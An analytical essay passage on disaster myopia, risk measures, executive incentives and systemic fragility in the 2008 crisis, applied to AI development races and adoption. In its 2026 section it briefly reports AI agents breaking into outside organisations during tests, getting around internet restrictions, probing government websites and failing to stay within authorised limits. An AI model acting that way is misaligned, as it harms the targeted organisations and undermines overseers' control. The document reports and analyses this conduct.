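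They see the same pattern in some mortgage securities of the early 1990s, which banks had designed to be almost immune to early repayment as long as borrowers behaved as they had in the past. Then the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply, homeowners refinanced in unprecedented numbers, and investors dumped the securities and went back to government bonds.

The model assumes that people ignore the least likely state. A later paper, *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015), tries to explain which risks people ignore. It argues that people give too much weight to whatever recent news has made relatively more likely. Suppose an investor starts with a 20% probability of a loss, and a run of good news justifies lowering it to 5%. Because good news resembles a continuing boom, the investor lowers the odds of a loss further than the news justifies. If they divide those odds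 by ten, the 5% becomes about half a percent. By this account, people can neglect even a fairly likely loss when all the recent news has been good.

### A risk measure with the same blind spot

Banks supplement intuition with standard tools such as Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a position will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If a position has a 99% monthly VaR of 10 million, it should lose no more than 10 million in 99 months out of 100. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be in the remaining month.

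Suppose a position earns 1 million in an ordinary month but has a 0.5% chance each month of losing 300 million. Selling insurance against a market crash works roughly like this. The 99% monthly VaR shows no loss, because the big loss has a probability below 1% and so falls outside the 99% of outcomes that VaR covers. Yet the position loses about 0.5 million a month on average (0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 300).

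The trading record doesn't help much. The chance of getting through 60 months without the big loss is 0.995 to the power of 60, or 74%. About three quarters of such positions will therefore show five unbroken years of profit, and the people running them will seem very good at their jobs. The position would break even if the monthly chance of the loss were 1 in 301. To rule out a higher chance with 95% confidence from the position's record alone, a risk manager would need about 900 months (75 years) without the big loss.

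A 99.9% VaR would show the full 300 million, but only if somebody had included the 0.5% probability in the model. Estimating that probability is the bigger difficulty. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, whom Cornand and Gimet quote, observed that banks had calibrated their models very precisely to the decade before 2007, which was unusually calm. He estimated that this would have led them to price options that protect against any fall in British shares around 45% too low. The error would have been larger, nearer 90%, for options that pay only if shares lose more than half their value.

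Better use of the same tools might have helped. Löffler (2008) applied standard statistical models to American house prices, using only what was available in 2005 or earlier. The models produced stress scenarios worse than the fall that followed, at probabilities that banks claimed to consider. He concluded that either risk managers had failed to use their tools or bank managers had overruled the risk managers. If bank managers overruled a sound warning, their incentives may have been the problem.

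### What analysts wrote and what managers bought

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) separates what people failed to understand from what they thought unlikely. The rise in foreclosures on subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers, depended on how far house prices fell and how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices. Lenders could have been wrong about either. Gerardi and colleagues read what analysts at large investment banks had written about these mortgages between 2004 and 2006.

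Most of the analysts understood very well what falling house prices would do. In August 2005 one bank published five price scenarios, with a probability for each. Gerardi and colleagues call the bank only Bank B, but a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* attributes what appears to be the same report to Lehman Brothers. The passage adds the losses that the analysts forecast for the milder scenarios.

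| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | 1–6% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% | 1–6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The meltdown scenario roughly came true. House prices fell slightly faster than 5% a year over the next three years, and by 2008 the market expected losses of 17% to 22% on comparable loans. The analysts had predicted the consequences of a meltdown almost exactly, but they gave it a probability of only 5%, so it added less than one percentage point to their average expected loss. They also didn't discuss what a meltdown would mean, although their tables implied widespread defaults even among highly rated securities.

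Analysts at other banks had similar blind spots. One team wrote that a national fall in house prices seemed remote because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. Another bank's analysts correctly objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. In June 2005 an analyst declined to project losses for sharp price falls because the data contained no meaningful falls. Subprime loans had hardly existed before 1998, so nearly all the data on them came from a period of rising prices. Property records from Massachusetts, where prices had dropped in the early 1990s, would have given a much better idea of such losses, but apparently few people in the industry used them.

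The rating agency Standard & Poor's made the opposite mistake. It examined a severe fall in prices, of 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, but expected losses of only 5.8% and no harm to any investment-grade security. Analysts at one bank said their own loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Both remained optimistic about subprime mortgages, for different reasons.

One crash does not prove that the 5% probability was wrong, because events with that probability happen one time in 20. The reports contain better evidence against the analysts. Most of them thought a 20% nationwide fall was impossible, and some kept seeing signs of recovery long after prices had started to drop. One bank titled its regular update "Near the bottom" in September 2007, and the next one that Gerardi and colleagues list, with a title beginning "UGLY!", came out six weeks later.

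Economists still disagree about whether this was neglect or just a low estimate of the risk. Researchers have even summarised the same paper, Foote, Gerardi and Willen's *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions* (2012), in two different ways. Gennaioli and colleagues write that investors did not contemplate a fall as large as the one that occurred. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, cite it as showing that the top investment banks were fully aware of a possible crash but gave it an irrationally small probability. Both summaries could be right if the banks had considered a crash, but a much smaller one.

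Analysts at banks like Lehman also had a reason to sound optimistic in public, because their banks sold mortgage securities. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) avoided this problem in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by examining the personal home purchases and sales, from 2004 to 2006, of mid-level managers in securitised finance, the business of turning loans into securities. Managers who privately expected a crash should have sold their houses, moved to cheaper ones or at least avoided buying more.

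In *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, Kling quotes the finding that these managers instead increased their exposure to housing during the boom by buying second homes and moving into more expensive ones. The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. The managers' home portfolios also performed significantly worse than those of comparison groups.

This is good evidence that many people in the business believed in the boom, although people buy houses to live in as well as to invest. It doesn't show what the chief executives thought. It also doesn't show that pay was unimportant, because people who earn more by being optimistic may convince themselves and then spend their own money accordingly.

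### Credit booms and bank shares

Lehman's analysts and a sample of managers in a single boom are a narrow basis for a general theory. Baron and Xiong looked for the same error over a longer period, in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. They measured credit booms by how fast bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years. Then they looked for crashes in bank shares, which they defined as losses of more than 30% in a quarter relative to a safe investment.

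Crashes were more likely after credit booms. On average, the chance of at least one crash within three years was 19.3%. When credit growth was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not exceptional difference, the chance rose by 5.4 percentage points. Shareholders who recognised this danger would have paid less for bank shares during the boom, and the lower price would have given them a higher average return to compensate for it.

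Each extra standard deviation of credit growth came with a three-year return on bank shares that was 11.4 percentage points lower. After booms above the 95th percentile of a country's past experience, bank shares did 37.3% worse on average over three years than a safe investment. A greater appetite for risk can't easily explain this, since even shareholders who don't mind risk should want an average return at least as high as a safe one. Government rescues also explain less about shareholders' behaviour than about that of depositors and lenders, because shareholders often lose heavily in a crisis.

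The finding holds when Baron and Xiong exclude the two most famous crises, when they use only data from 1950 to 2003, and when they group the booms into 19 historical episodes and count each once, but 19 is a small sample. Investors in 1925 or 1985 didn't have this data set, and they may have made reasonable forecasts from the little they knew. The results show that shareholders as a group were too optimistic in booms, but not whether they had forgotten earlier crashes, had extrapolated from good news or had never had the information.

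If investors overlook the risk, share prices won't reflect it. Baron and Xiong therefore think that supervisors should pay more attention to quantities such as the growth of lending.

### AI without a record of losses

AI has no equivalent of the 1920–2012 series. General-purpose models have been in wide use for only a few years, and developers keep replacing them, so a good record for one model may be weak evidence about its successor. In Guttentag and Herring's terms, AI is much closer to an economy than to a flood plain.

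Testing helps with ordinary errors, but a limited number of tests can miss rare failures, just as the trading record can miss rare losses. If an AI system gets through 1,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. More tests without a serious failure would lower this upper limit, provided they resemble real use. Tests are less informative about many systems failing together, because each test usually covers only one system.

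Disaster myopia in the strict sense also requires a past disaster that people have begun to forget, and AI hasn't had one on the scale of 2008. If the availability heuristic applies to AI, it could even make people overestimate some risks. People judge probability partly by what they can imagine, and decades of films have made a robot uprising very easy to imagine. They may still underestimate less dramatic dangers that are harder to imagine, such as many lenders' credit models all misjudging the same borrowers.

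The most developed argument about AI and rare losses comes from finance. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect AI to smooth out small market fluctuations and make extreme ones worse. AI can process information faster and better than people, which should help traders correct small errors in prices. But in a crisis, each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. A firm does best to keep lending to a troubled bank if the others will, but to withdraw its money first if they won't. Firms whose AI systems draw on the same data may reach the same decision almost at once, so a run that used to take days could be over much sooner.

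A market can become calmer and more dangerous at the same time. In one hypothetical market, monthly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%. Its 99% monthly VaR is a loss of 9.3%, and a 30% fall in a month practically never happens. In a second market, the standard deviation is only 3% in ordinary months, but each month has a 0.5% chance of a 30% crash. Its 99% VaR is a loss of only 7.7%. By that measure the second market is safer, even though it crashes about once every 17 years. Traders who relied on VaR would feel free to take larger positions there, and so would people who judge danger by what they can remember.

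AI systems may not be much better than people at spotting the risk of rare losses. Danielsson (2025) writes in *AI and financial stability* that the financial system produces terabytes of data every day, but crises come only about once in 43 years, so almost all of the data describe ordinary conditions. He concludes that AI will not learn much about crises. At that frequency, there is a more than 60% chance that 20 years of data would contain no crisis. His lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), list as a current concern that firms may rely too much on models that have been performing well. That would be a form of disaster myopia in which firms place their confidence in a model rather than in the market.

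Very little of this rests on observation of AI, and no AI-driven financial crisis has happened yet. It is well established that crises are rare and that data about them are scarce. In Danielsson and Uthemann's formal analysis, faster and more severe crises follow from assumptions about how AI systems process information and respond to each other. It is conjecture that real systems behave this way at a scale that matters, or that they will make ordinary days calmer.

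Language models could instead help people keep rare losses in mind, because their training data include detailed accounts of the crashes of 1929 and 2008. After fifteen calm years, a model's output might include the risk of a crash that a young trader would overlook. This is also conjecture, and it would help only if somebody asked about the risk and took the answer seriously.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 should change minds

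During 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. If people judge danger by what comes easily to mind, such news should weaken disaster myopia, and there are some signs that it has. The share of respondents to the Federal Reserve's survey who worried about cyberattacks more than doubled between spring and autumn, although the survey does not show why.

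However, the effect may be narrow. After a break-in, people can easily picture another one, but they are no more likely to consider that a bank and its competitors use the same credit model. The incidents also ended without a systemic loss, which people can take as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work.

In the 2015 model by Gennaioli and colleagues, investors who have seen mostly good news treat an occasional bad item as an aberration. When enough bad news has accumulated, they change their minds abruptly and overreact. The researchers think this may explain why investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in early 2008 but panicked after Lehman failed that September. If people respond to AI in the same way, concern would stay too low through several incidents and then become excessive after another that might be no worse than the earlier ones.

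How much the 2026 incidents should change estimates of systemic risk depends on how likely they would be in a safe world. Suppose a regulator sees a 5% chance that AI is on course for a systemic failure. The regulator thinks a year like 2026 would have an 80% chance of occurring if AI is on that course, and a 20% chance otherwise. The incidents should then raise the estimate from 5% to about 17%. If such incidents are just as likely in a safe world, because developers are deliberately testing the limits of their systems, the estimate should stay at 5%. People who agree about what happened in 2026 can therefore reasonably disagree about how much risk it indicates.

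### The possibility that the risk is small

People may also ignore a rare risk because it is small. Most imaginable disasters never happen, and a company that prepared for all of them would have little time for other work. The threshold heuristic is a sensible way to save attention if the losses people ignore are modest.

Lowering an estimate as the calm continues can also be sensible. A simple statistical rule that initially treats every possible yearly chance of a disaster as equally likely puts the chance at 1 in 12 after ten quiet years and 1 in 52 after fifty. Guttentag and Herring point out in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a rational statistician and a forgetful banker behave the same way. Falling concern during a long calm therefore does not by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

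But the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. The position with a 0.5% chance of losing 300 million had an expected loss, and treating that chance as zero made it look profitable. The same reasoning applies to AI only if the possible loss is large enough, and its size is as uncertain as its probability.

In finance, researchers can partly distinguish neglect of a risk from a correct low estimate, because they have decades of share prices and know what the managers bought. No such evidence exists for AI, so disaster myopia remains unproven there. The symptom that Guttentag and Herring described is easier to check. Financial authorities still lack the data to say how heavily banks depend on the same few AI suppliers, so supervisors have no good basis for calling that exposure small.

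## Who collects the gains and who bears the losses

A company can estimate a risk correctly and still take it, because it keeps the gains while other people bear most of the losses. Underestimating the risk makes the company even more likely to take it.

### A decision rule

Suppose a company can release a product that earns money now but may cause a disaster later. If the company cares only about its own expected profit, it will go ahead when

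B > s × p × L / (1 + r)^T

The terms are:

- B, the company's gain now;
- s, the share of the loss that the company would bear;
- p, the probability of the loss;
- L, the size of the loss;
- r, the yearly discount rate, at which the company marks down future money for each year it has to wait;
- T, the number of years until the loss.

In a hypothetical case, a product earns 100 million today and has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 50 billion in ten years. Society bears the entire loss. At a discount rate of 2%, the expected loss is about 820 million in today's money, far more than the gain, so society should reject the product.

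Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, caps the company's loss at 5 billion, or 10% of the total. The company also discounts the future at 12% a year. Its expected cost is therefore only about 32 million, so it proceeds.

| Share of the loss borne | Discount rate | Expected cost today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 820 million | Decline |
| All | 12% | 322 million | Decline |
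| 10% | 2% | 82 million | Proceed |
| 10% | 12% | 32 million | Proceed |

The liability cap alone is enough to change the decision here. The higher discount rate is not, because a company that had to pay for the whole loss would go ahead only if it discounted the future at about 26% a year or more. If the disaster were more than about 20 years away, though, a rate of 12% would be enough without the cap. Discounting therefore matters most for distant harms, while the cap matters even for a disaster next year.

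The rule leaves out gains to other people. If the product's users gained 800 million in addition to the company's 100 million, the total would exceed 820 million and the product would benefit society overall. A company that bore the whole loss but collected only its own 100 million would be too cautious and reject it. Private incentives can therefore hold back a good product or encourage a dangerous one, depending on whether more of the benefits or more of the harms fall on outsiders.

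### How far ahead companies look

The 12% in the example is realistic. The speech *The Short Long* (Haldane and Davies, 2011) cites a survey in which chief executives at large American companies applied discount rates of around 12% to future income, much more than shareholders or lenders earned on average. In another survey it cites, over three quarters of 401 executives said they would give up economic value to make their earnings look smoother.

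Haldane and Davies wanted to know whether investors are impatient too. In theory, a share is worth the dividends it will pay plus its eventual sale price, with each amount discounted for the wait and for the company's riskiness. Haldane and Davies also multiplied each amount by a factor, x, for every year of waiting. Investors discount normally if x is 1, but if it is 0.95 they mark a payment down by an extra 5% a year.

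Even a small extra discount can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a project costs $60 and pays $10 a year for ten years. The payments are worth about $65 today with normal discounting, but only $52 with the extra discount (x = 0.95), so an impatient investor turns down a project that is worth more than it costs. The same investor may also choose the worst of several projects because it pays soonest.

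They estimated x from the share prices and dividends of 624 British and American companies. It was almost exactly 1 between 1985 and 1994, and about 0.94 between 1995 and 2004. From this and their other estimates, they put excess discounting at 5% to 10% a year. Financial companies had the highest x of the seven industries, 0.965 for the whole period, which indicates the least short-termism. Short-termism among investors is therefore unlikely to explain why finance in particular went wrong.

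The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Are financial markets ‘short-termist’?* objects that Haldane assumed savers require the same return over every period. People may reasonably want more for tying up their money for longer. The formal model does allow safe interest rates to vary with the length of the investment, but it holds each company's risk premium constant. If investors consider distant profits riskier than near ones, their caution would look like short-sightedness in the results.

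The evidence does not fit AI companies well. Much of this year's capital spending by large technology companies goes on data centres that will take years to pay for themselves. These companies seem willing to wait for gains they expect to collect. If they neglect distant harms, a more likely reason than impatience is that others would bear them.

### What executives took out of Bear Stearns and Lehman

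A company's managers may bear even less of a loss than its owners do. Many commentators thought this could not explain the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman in 2008, because their top executives lost fortunes. Shares held by Lehman's chief executive, worth about $931 million at their peak, became worthless.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) estimated how much the top five executives at each bank received before the collapse. The table gives the totals for 2000 to 2008 in millions of 2009 dollars, excluding salaries.

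| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Sales of shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what remained after the crash | 29 | 0 |
| Total received | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings in 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

The executives came out well ahead, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither bank took back bonuses paid on profits that later turned into losses. Executives had to wait five years before selling most of their share awards, but they had worked at the banks so long that another batch became available each year. They therefore had good reason to care about the current share price, even if supporting it raised the risk of a later collapse.

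Some inputs are rough because the banks didn't disclose every executive's pay and holdings in every year. Bebchuk and colleagues generally counted missing pay as zero, so their estimate of the total received is too low.

The figures show that the executives could profit from taking too much risk, but not that this was why they took it. They kept many shares they could have sold, so they evidently didn't expect an imminent collapse, and they would have made much more if the banks had survived. Bebchuk and colleagues make both points. Their evidence does refute the argument that the executives' losses prove their incentives were sound.

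A comparison across banks gives less support to the idea that badly designed pay caused the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found that large cash bonuses and stock options didn't predict worse performance. They also found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' incentives were closer to those of shareholders. If anything, these banks did worse. When a chief executive's wealth was one standard deviation more closely tied to the share price, the bank's share returns in the crisis were 9.6% lower, according to the World Bank's *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*.

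This is a correlation, and banks whose chief executives own a lot of shares may differ in other ways. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that executives ruined their banks by cheating their shareholders. It fits much better with the view that shareholders wanted the risk, because their own losses were limited and lenders, taxpayers and the wider economy would bear the rest. An executive who served those shareholders faithfully would take more risk than society would want. The study compares executives' incentives with shareholders', so it does not test whether shareholders' incentives matched everyone else's.

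### Mistakes and incentives

Mistaken beliefs are the main alternative explanation, and they can have exactly the same effect in the decision rule as bad incentives. A company that would bear the whole loss and discounts at 2%, but thinks the probability of the loss is 0.2% instead of 2%, expects a cost of 82 million and proceeds. Capping its liability at a tenth of the loss would give the same result. Somebody who sees only the decision can't tell whether a mistaken belief or a bad incentive caused it.

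People's private choices are more informative. Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that managers in mortgage finance bought more housing during the boom. Those managers acted as if they believed in the boom, and so did the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman who held on to their shares. It is therefore unlikely that most of them secretly expected a crash and took the money anyway.

Incentives may still explain why they held those beliefs. In the earlier example, the company with limited liability and a 12% discount rate would go ahead unless it put the probability of disaster above about 6%. It would make the same choice at 0.2% as at 2%, so it has no financial reason to find out which probability is right. The difference matters to society, which would decline at anything above about 0.24%. A company can therefore be sincerely mistaken because it had no reason to pay for better information.

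The most plausible account of the 2008 crisis is that few people at the banks foresaw the disaster, and the way they earned their money gave them little reason to look for it. The available studies don't show how much the lack of foresight and the pay each contributed. This matters for policy, because better data won't change a decision that is profitable for the manager anyway, and exposing managers to more of the loss won't help much if they think it will never happen.

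### Competition

Competition can make even a cautious company take the risk. If a rival would take customers worth 900 million should the company refuse to release the product, releasing it is worth a billion in total. The company would then release it even if it had to pay for the whole expected loss of 820 million. It may also tell itself that a rival will cause the disaster anyway, so its own release adds little to the probability.

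Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers about a similar problem in finance in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). Investors judge fund managers against their competitors. A manager can beat the others for years by taking tail risks that have yet to cause a loss. Managers can also protect themselves by buying whatever the others are buying, because if the investment fails, they all lose at once and none looks worse than average. Rajan feared that the two temptations together would make the financial system more fragile.

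In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about the competitive pressure to keep making loans for corporate buyouts. He expected the boom to end, but he wrongly thought there was too much money around for the trouble in subprime mortgages to stop those loans. His remark therefore doesn't show that bankers knew what was coming and carried on regardless, although people often quote it as proof.

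### Races between AI developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, for instance, there is a 40% chance that all goes well and a 60% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

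The outcome depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly below the leader's safety level minus the leader's head start. Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower if the leader's safety level is greater than the head start divided by e. The leader therefore can't exceed that level without giving up first place.

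With a head start of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. Doubling the head start raises it to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If the head start stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower then has much less reason to take a big risk to win.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can information about rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must sacrifice to win. But the effect of information differs between models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Knowing more about a rival may encourage a team to overtake it, but can also reassure the team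 that the rival is keeping to an agreement.

Gan tries to estimate how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition between labs. Gan considers three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but a lab that slows down alone may lose the commercial prize. A catastrophe would wipe out all three. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, their best choice would be to take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

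The slower pace is best for the labs' owners. Gan doesn't count losses to anyone else, or the benefits customers would lose by waiting. The labs hurt themselves by racing, as two shops can in a price war.

Most of the hurry in this model must come from the wish to win, because impatience and shared losses explain only a small part of it. The labs discount the future at 0.25% a month, and each counts only its own third of the losses. Without a prize to compete for, each lab would therefore keep slowing down as long as another month's delay reduced the hazard (the running total of risk over the whole period) by more than 0.75%. At their racing speed, another month would reduce it by 8.3%.

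This conclusion depends heavily on how Gan set up the model. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration rather than an estimate. If the chance is 25% instead, competition explains 44% of the difference in risk on average, down from 65%. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, and set the strength of competition to match. If real labs hurry because they think the danger is small, Gan would be wrongly attributing their haste to the prize.

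Companies can compete without racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then working with OpenAI, examines when developers would cooperate. They point out that companies already have some reasons to be careful, including customers, liability law and regulation. Competition can weaken these reasons if safety takes time that a rival might use to get ahead.

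Whether a developer is cautious can depend on what it expects a rival to do. Suppose two developers each get 8 if both are cautious and 2 if both race, and a cautious developer gets nothing if the other races. If racing against a cautious rival brings 10, racing is always better. If it brings only 6, caution is better for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious. Askell and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, increasing the gains that developers share, and reducing both the reward for racing while others are cautious and the harm to a cautious developer when others race. They also warned that describing AI development as a race can make developers trust each other less.

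### Adopting AI too fast without a race

Firms can also move too fast when nobody is racing. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models companies that use a new technology rather than those that develop it. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

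Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. A sector should adopt it when the extra output gained that year is greater than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is the probability that the technology is dangerous, multiplied by the yearly rate at which the danger would appear, the probability that the sector can't switch back, and the loss if it can't.

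In their illustration, the new technology starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully.

Firms make the same calculation but count only the damage that falls on them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, this is the square root of the total damage, so a firm in a sector facing damage of four times its output counts only twice its output. According to their formula, about 29% of sectors should have switched to the technology after 30 years, but when firms decide for themselves, about 92% have. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms,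 which might therefore adopt the technology early.

If the possible damage is large, society should adopt the new technology more slowly when it improves faster, because its harmful uses become more powerful along with the useful ones. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that waiting a few years loses relatively little. In the illustration, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, however, faster improvement is a good reason to adopt it sooner.

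Some of the model's assumptions may make caution look better than it is. The model assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, some early adoption would be worthwhile, perhaps in a few sectors where mistakes are easy to undo. The model also assumes that firms collect all the benefits. In practice, customers usually get some of them, which can make firms adopt too slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the numbers are very uncertain, so the 40 years shouldn't be read as a forecast. The more reliable result is that firms will adopt too early if they capture most of the benefits and bear only some of the damage.

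A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the damage it is expected to do to others, but the government would need to know how large that damage is. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors choose freely and make the most dangerous sectors wait. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this simpler policy would be better than leaving the decision to firms.

### What AI developers did in 2026

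AI developers' behaviour in 2026 partly fits these models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote that policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with such a policy will drop its caution when the race is closest. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way, taking only as much care over safety as its head start allows.

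However, developers did slow down later in the year, mostly after incidents that outsiders could see. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations, halted its external cyber evaluations and stopped some riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

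In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in the training and use of its most capable models. Press reports linked the pause to things that had already gone wrong. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that had got around internet restrictions a few days earlier, while the Associated Press cited agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

A company that cared only about profit might have paused in these cases too. After a break-in, another seems more likely and much closer, and the company can expect to pay for it through investigations and lost customers. In the decision rule, p and s have risen and T has fallen. These pauses are good evidence that developers respond to losses they can see, but weak evidence that they would give up money to prevent distant losses that fall mainly on others.

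A pause based on a forecast is a better test. Reuters reported one on 7 August in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework, so it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. But it had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier, and that incident may well have influenced the decision. The pause also covered only some of the work, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

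The next model is a stronger example. In September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI acted before the model had caused any reported harm outside the company. But the decision followed a summer of incidents. A model that ignores its limits could also cost OpenAI a lot of money, so the decision doesn't show what a developer would do about a danger that threatened only other people.

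Some developers now want a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

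We would expect developers caught in a harmful race to ask for a common rule but decline to slow down alone. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if all the labs followed the rule. But a company near the front might also support a common pace because it would protect its lead. Public statements aren't enough to tell which motive applies, and neither company promised to develop its models at a particular speed.

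The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, does not limit speed either. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan calculates that the accord would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. But in the model, even requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

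## How choices that are safe for each firm endanger the system

A system can become more fragile even if every firm in it judges its own risks correctly and pays for its own losses. A decision that makes one firm less likely to fail can also make it more likely that many firms fail together. A supervisor who examines firms one at a time will see only the improvement. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* uses the term "fallacy of composition" for the belief that a financial system is stable if each firm in it is stable.

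### Safer banks in a riskier system

Banks normally reduce risk by spreading their money over several markets. Suppose two banks each have 100 to invest in either or both of two markets, and a bank fails if it loses more than 12. Each year, each market has an 8% chance of falling by 20% and a 2% chance of falling by 60%, independently of the other.

If two banks each put all their money into a different market, each fails whenever its market falls, which happens in 10% of years. If a bank instead splits its money evenly between the two markets, it survives a 20% fall in one of them because it loses only 10% of its money. It then fails only when one market falls by 60% or both fall, which happens in 4.6% of years. No other split makes the bank safer. But if both banks split their money evenly, they hold the same investments and always fail together.

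| Yearly chance that | Each bank in a different market | Both banks split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| a particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Whether this is bad for society depends on the cost of a double failure. An economy can usually cope with one failed bank because other banks take over its customers and buy its assets, but no bank is left to do that if they all fail at once. If a single failure costs 1, the even split is worse whenever a double failure costs more than 5. At a cost of 10, for example, the expected cost rises from 0.28 to 0.46 a year, although each bank has more than halved its own risk of failure.

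Whether diversification endangers the system also depends on the size of the losses. If markets fell just as often but never by more than 20%, the evenly split banks would fail only in the 1% of years when both markets fell, and diversification would do no harm. If every fall were 60%, splitting the money would raise a bank's own risk to 19%, so a careful bank wouldn't do it. The conflict between each bank's safety and the system's arises when diversification protects banks against ordinary losses but not extreme ones. A regulator then has to choose between letting each bank be as safe as it can and making banks differ, which leaves each more likely to fail.

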